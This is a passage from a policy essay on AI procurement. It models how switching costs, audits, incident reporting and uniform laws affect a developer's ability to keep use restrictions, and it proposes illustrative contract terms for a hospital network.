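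Lower switching costs can make the ban less secure. Suppose the two sides can't pay each other, and the developer values the ban at 50 and earns 60 from the agency. If switching costs the agency 50, the developer can refuse to drop the ban and still keep its customer, but if switching costs 10, refusing would lose the developer the 60, so it drops the ban. A developer that values the ban at 150 would still refuse, but the agency would then take its tracking to the rival, and the residents would be no better off.

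If payments are possible, the developer that values the ban at 150 can keep both the ban and the agency as a customer by cutting its price by a little over 20. It would still earn almost 40. At the higher switching cost, it could have raised its price by almost 20. Portability therefore costs the developer 40 but doesn't remove the ban.

Portability also gives the agency less reason to force the developer to give in. Suppose the agency has the power to do so, but lawsuits, delays and the distrust of other suppliers would cost it 110. When switching costs 50, coercion leaves the agency with 190, more than it would get by staying or leaving. When switching costs 10, leaving is worth 200, so the agency does better to leave.

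This assumes that coercion costs the agency the same in both cases. The cost might be lower when the developer is about to lose the agency's business anyway, because the developer would then give in to any penalty above 90, instead of only to one above 150. If the smaller penalty cost the agency less than 100 to impose, coercion would still be worthwhile. However, much of the cost probably doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. Anthropic could have sued over a milder sanction too, and it would still have made other suppliers nervous.

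### Independent audits and incident reports

Being able to leave helps a customer only if someone notices that a safeguard has failed. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a strong enough independent audit works at any level of lock-in, but they warn that real audits can become a formality because auditors and the companies they inspect may both want to appear rigorous. An audit adds little unless the auditor is independent, has proper access and can publish the results, and a regulator acts on them.

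Suppliers' own descriptions of their systems are a poor substitute for tests or outside evaluation. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that AI suppliers had completed for US local governments, and drew on interviews with 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. The form has 23 open questions on subjects such as data and testing. Suppliers often treated it as marketing or a low-risk formality, and many answers lacked the detail an agency would need to judge the system. The forms did help suppliers and agencies start talking, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using them alongside tests or outside evaluation.

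Mandatory incident reports give a regulator another source of evidence. In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, a customer with high lock-in and no independent audit faces expected harm of 0.37. If a reporting duty adds an expected penalty of 0.2 whenever harm occurs, a fifth of the ordinary penalty for proven harm, re-solving their equations gives expected harm of about 0.19. If only half the incidents reach the regulator, the added penalty falls to 0.1 and expected harm is about 0.28, so about half the reduction in harm is lost.

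An auditor checking a use restriction has to examine the customer as well as the developer, because the customer might break it. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the office can learn little from this about what a particular ministry does with a model.

### Limits that bind every supplier

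If a law imposes the same limit on every supplier, an agency has no reason to switch to escape it. If the law forbids the tracking whichever model the agency uses, the rival's value also falls by 40 a year. With a switching cost of 10, moving to the rival would leave the agency with 80 instead of 200, while staying is still worth 180. No developer can lawfully allow the tracking, so none can win the agency's business by offering it, and threats are pointless.

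The agency can still leave if poor security costs it more than 100. The law therefore protects the residents while letting the agency keep the benefits of portability. A contract alone can't do this because, as Tillipman notes, it binds only the parties that signed it.

The AI Act already contains some limits of this kind, such as a ban on AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A law that covered secret work would also need an inspector who could read classified logs.

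### A model set of terms

The terms below are for an imaginary hospital network in an EU country. It signs a three-year contract on 1 March 2027 and begins using the model on 1 June. An integrator connects the model to patients' records. The developer forbids the network from using the model to rank patients by expected cost when deciding whom to admit. The periods and amounts are illustrative.

| Subject | Date or trigger | What happens |
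|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | 1 March 2027 | The ban becomes an essential term. It covers by-products, later versions of the model and any handover |
| Suspected breach | The integrator learns of a forbidden ranking | It tells the developer and the auditor within two working days. The developer may block that function only |
| Disputed meaning | Either side asks the expert named in the contract | The disputed use pauses, except in a medical emergency. The expert decides within five working days, and the loser pays |
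| Relaxation | Both sides agree to loosen the ban | The developer publishes the change 60 days ahead and pays 10% of the annual fee to a patients' charity, which can enforce the payment |
| Security | The developer learns of a serious flaw | It tells the network within 24 hours and fixes the flaw within seven days. After that, the network pays no fee until the developer fixes it |
| New version | The developer plans to retire the current one | Both versions run for 90 days, and the new one may not reduce security, functions or compatibility |
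| Second supplier | 1 September 2027 | Another model handles at least 10% of routine work under the same ban. Every March, one department moves to it for a week as a test |
| Logs | 30 September 2027, then every three months | An independent auditor checks a sample and publishes a summary |
| Renewal price | 1 March 2030 | The price rises by no more than inflation plus two percentage points |
| Network leaves | Written notice | Two months' notice, a 30-day transition that the network can extend once, and 30 days to retrieve data, with no fee |
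| Developer leaves | Written notice | Service continues for six months under the same ban, and the network claims no damages for the departure |

The rule on new versions follows a clause for public buyers in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Special Terms Cloud services*, which allows changes only if the service doesn't get worse. Without such a limit, a supplier's one-sided change can force a customer into an expensive move, according to UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), written by staff of the UN's trade law body. The notes also mention a price cap tied to a consumer price index as an option.

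Suppose managers expect a shortage of beds that winter and, on Monday 11 September 2028, ask the integrator to add each patient's expected cost to the admissions list. The integrator has to report this by Wednesday. The developer blocks the new column, but doctors keep using the model for everything else. If the network asks the expert on Wednesday, it gets a decision by 20 September. The expert might allow a forecast of each patient's length of stay, which the hospitals need to plan shifts, but not a forecast of the cost.

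If the network still objects to the ban, it can leave. If it gave notice on 2 October, the transition would start on 2 December and the service would end on 1 January 2029, with the data available until 31 January. A hospital would probably prefer not to change systems over the new year, so the network could extend the transition into the spring. Leaving wouldn't immediately allow the network to rank patients by cost, because its contract with the second supplier contains the same ban. It would have to find a third supplier or ask the second to change the contract, and the second supplier would have to publish that change.

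Some developers may dislike so many conditions. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about US defence work and concluded that flexible, negotiated contracts attracted them more than fixed requirements. A small hospital network with little bargaining power could begin by asking for the restriction, the exit terms and the audited logs.

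A ministry that handles secrets would need an expert and an auditor with security clearances, and it might publish only the fact that a restriction had changed. If it ran the model on its own network, the developer couldn't block a forbidden function. The contract could instead require the ministry to pass an audit of the previous six months before it received each new version. A ministry that wanted frequent upgrades would then have a strong reason to allow the audit, but one that was content with its old version could refuse and keep using it.
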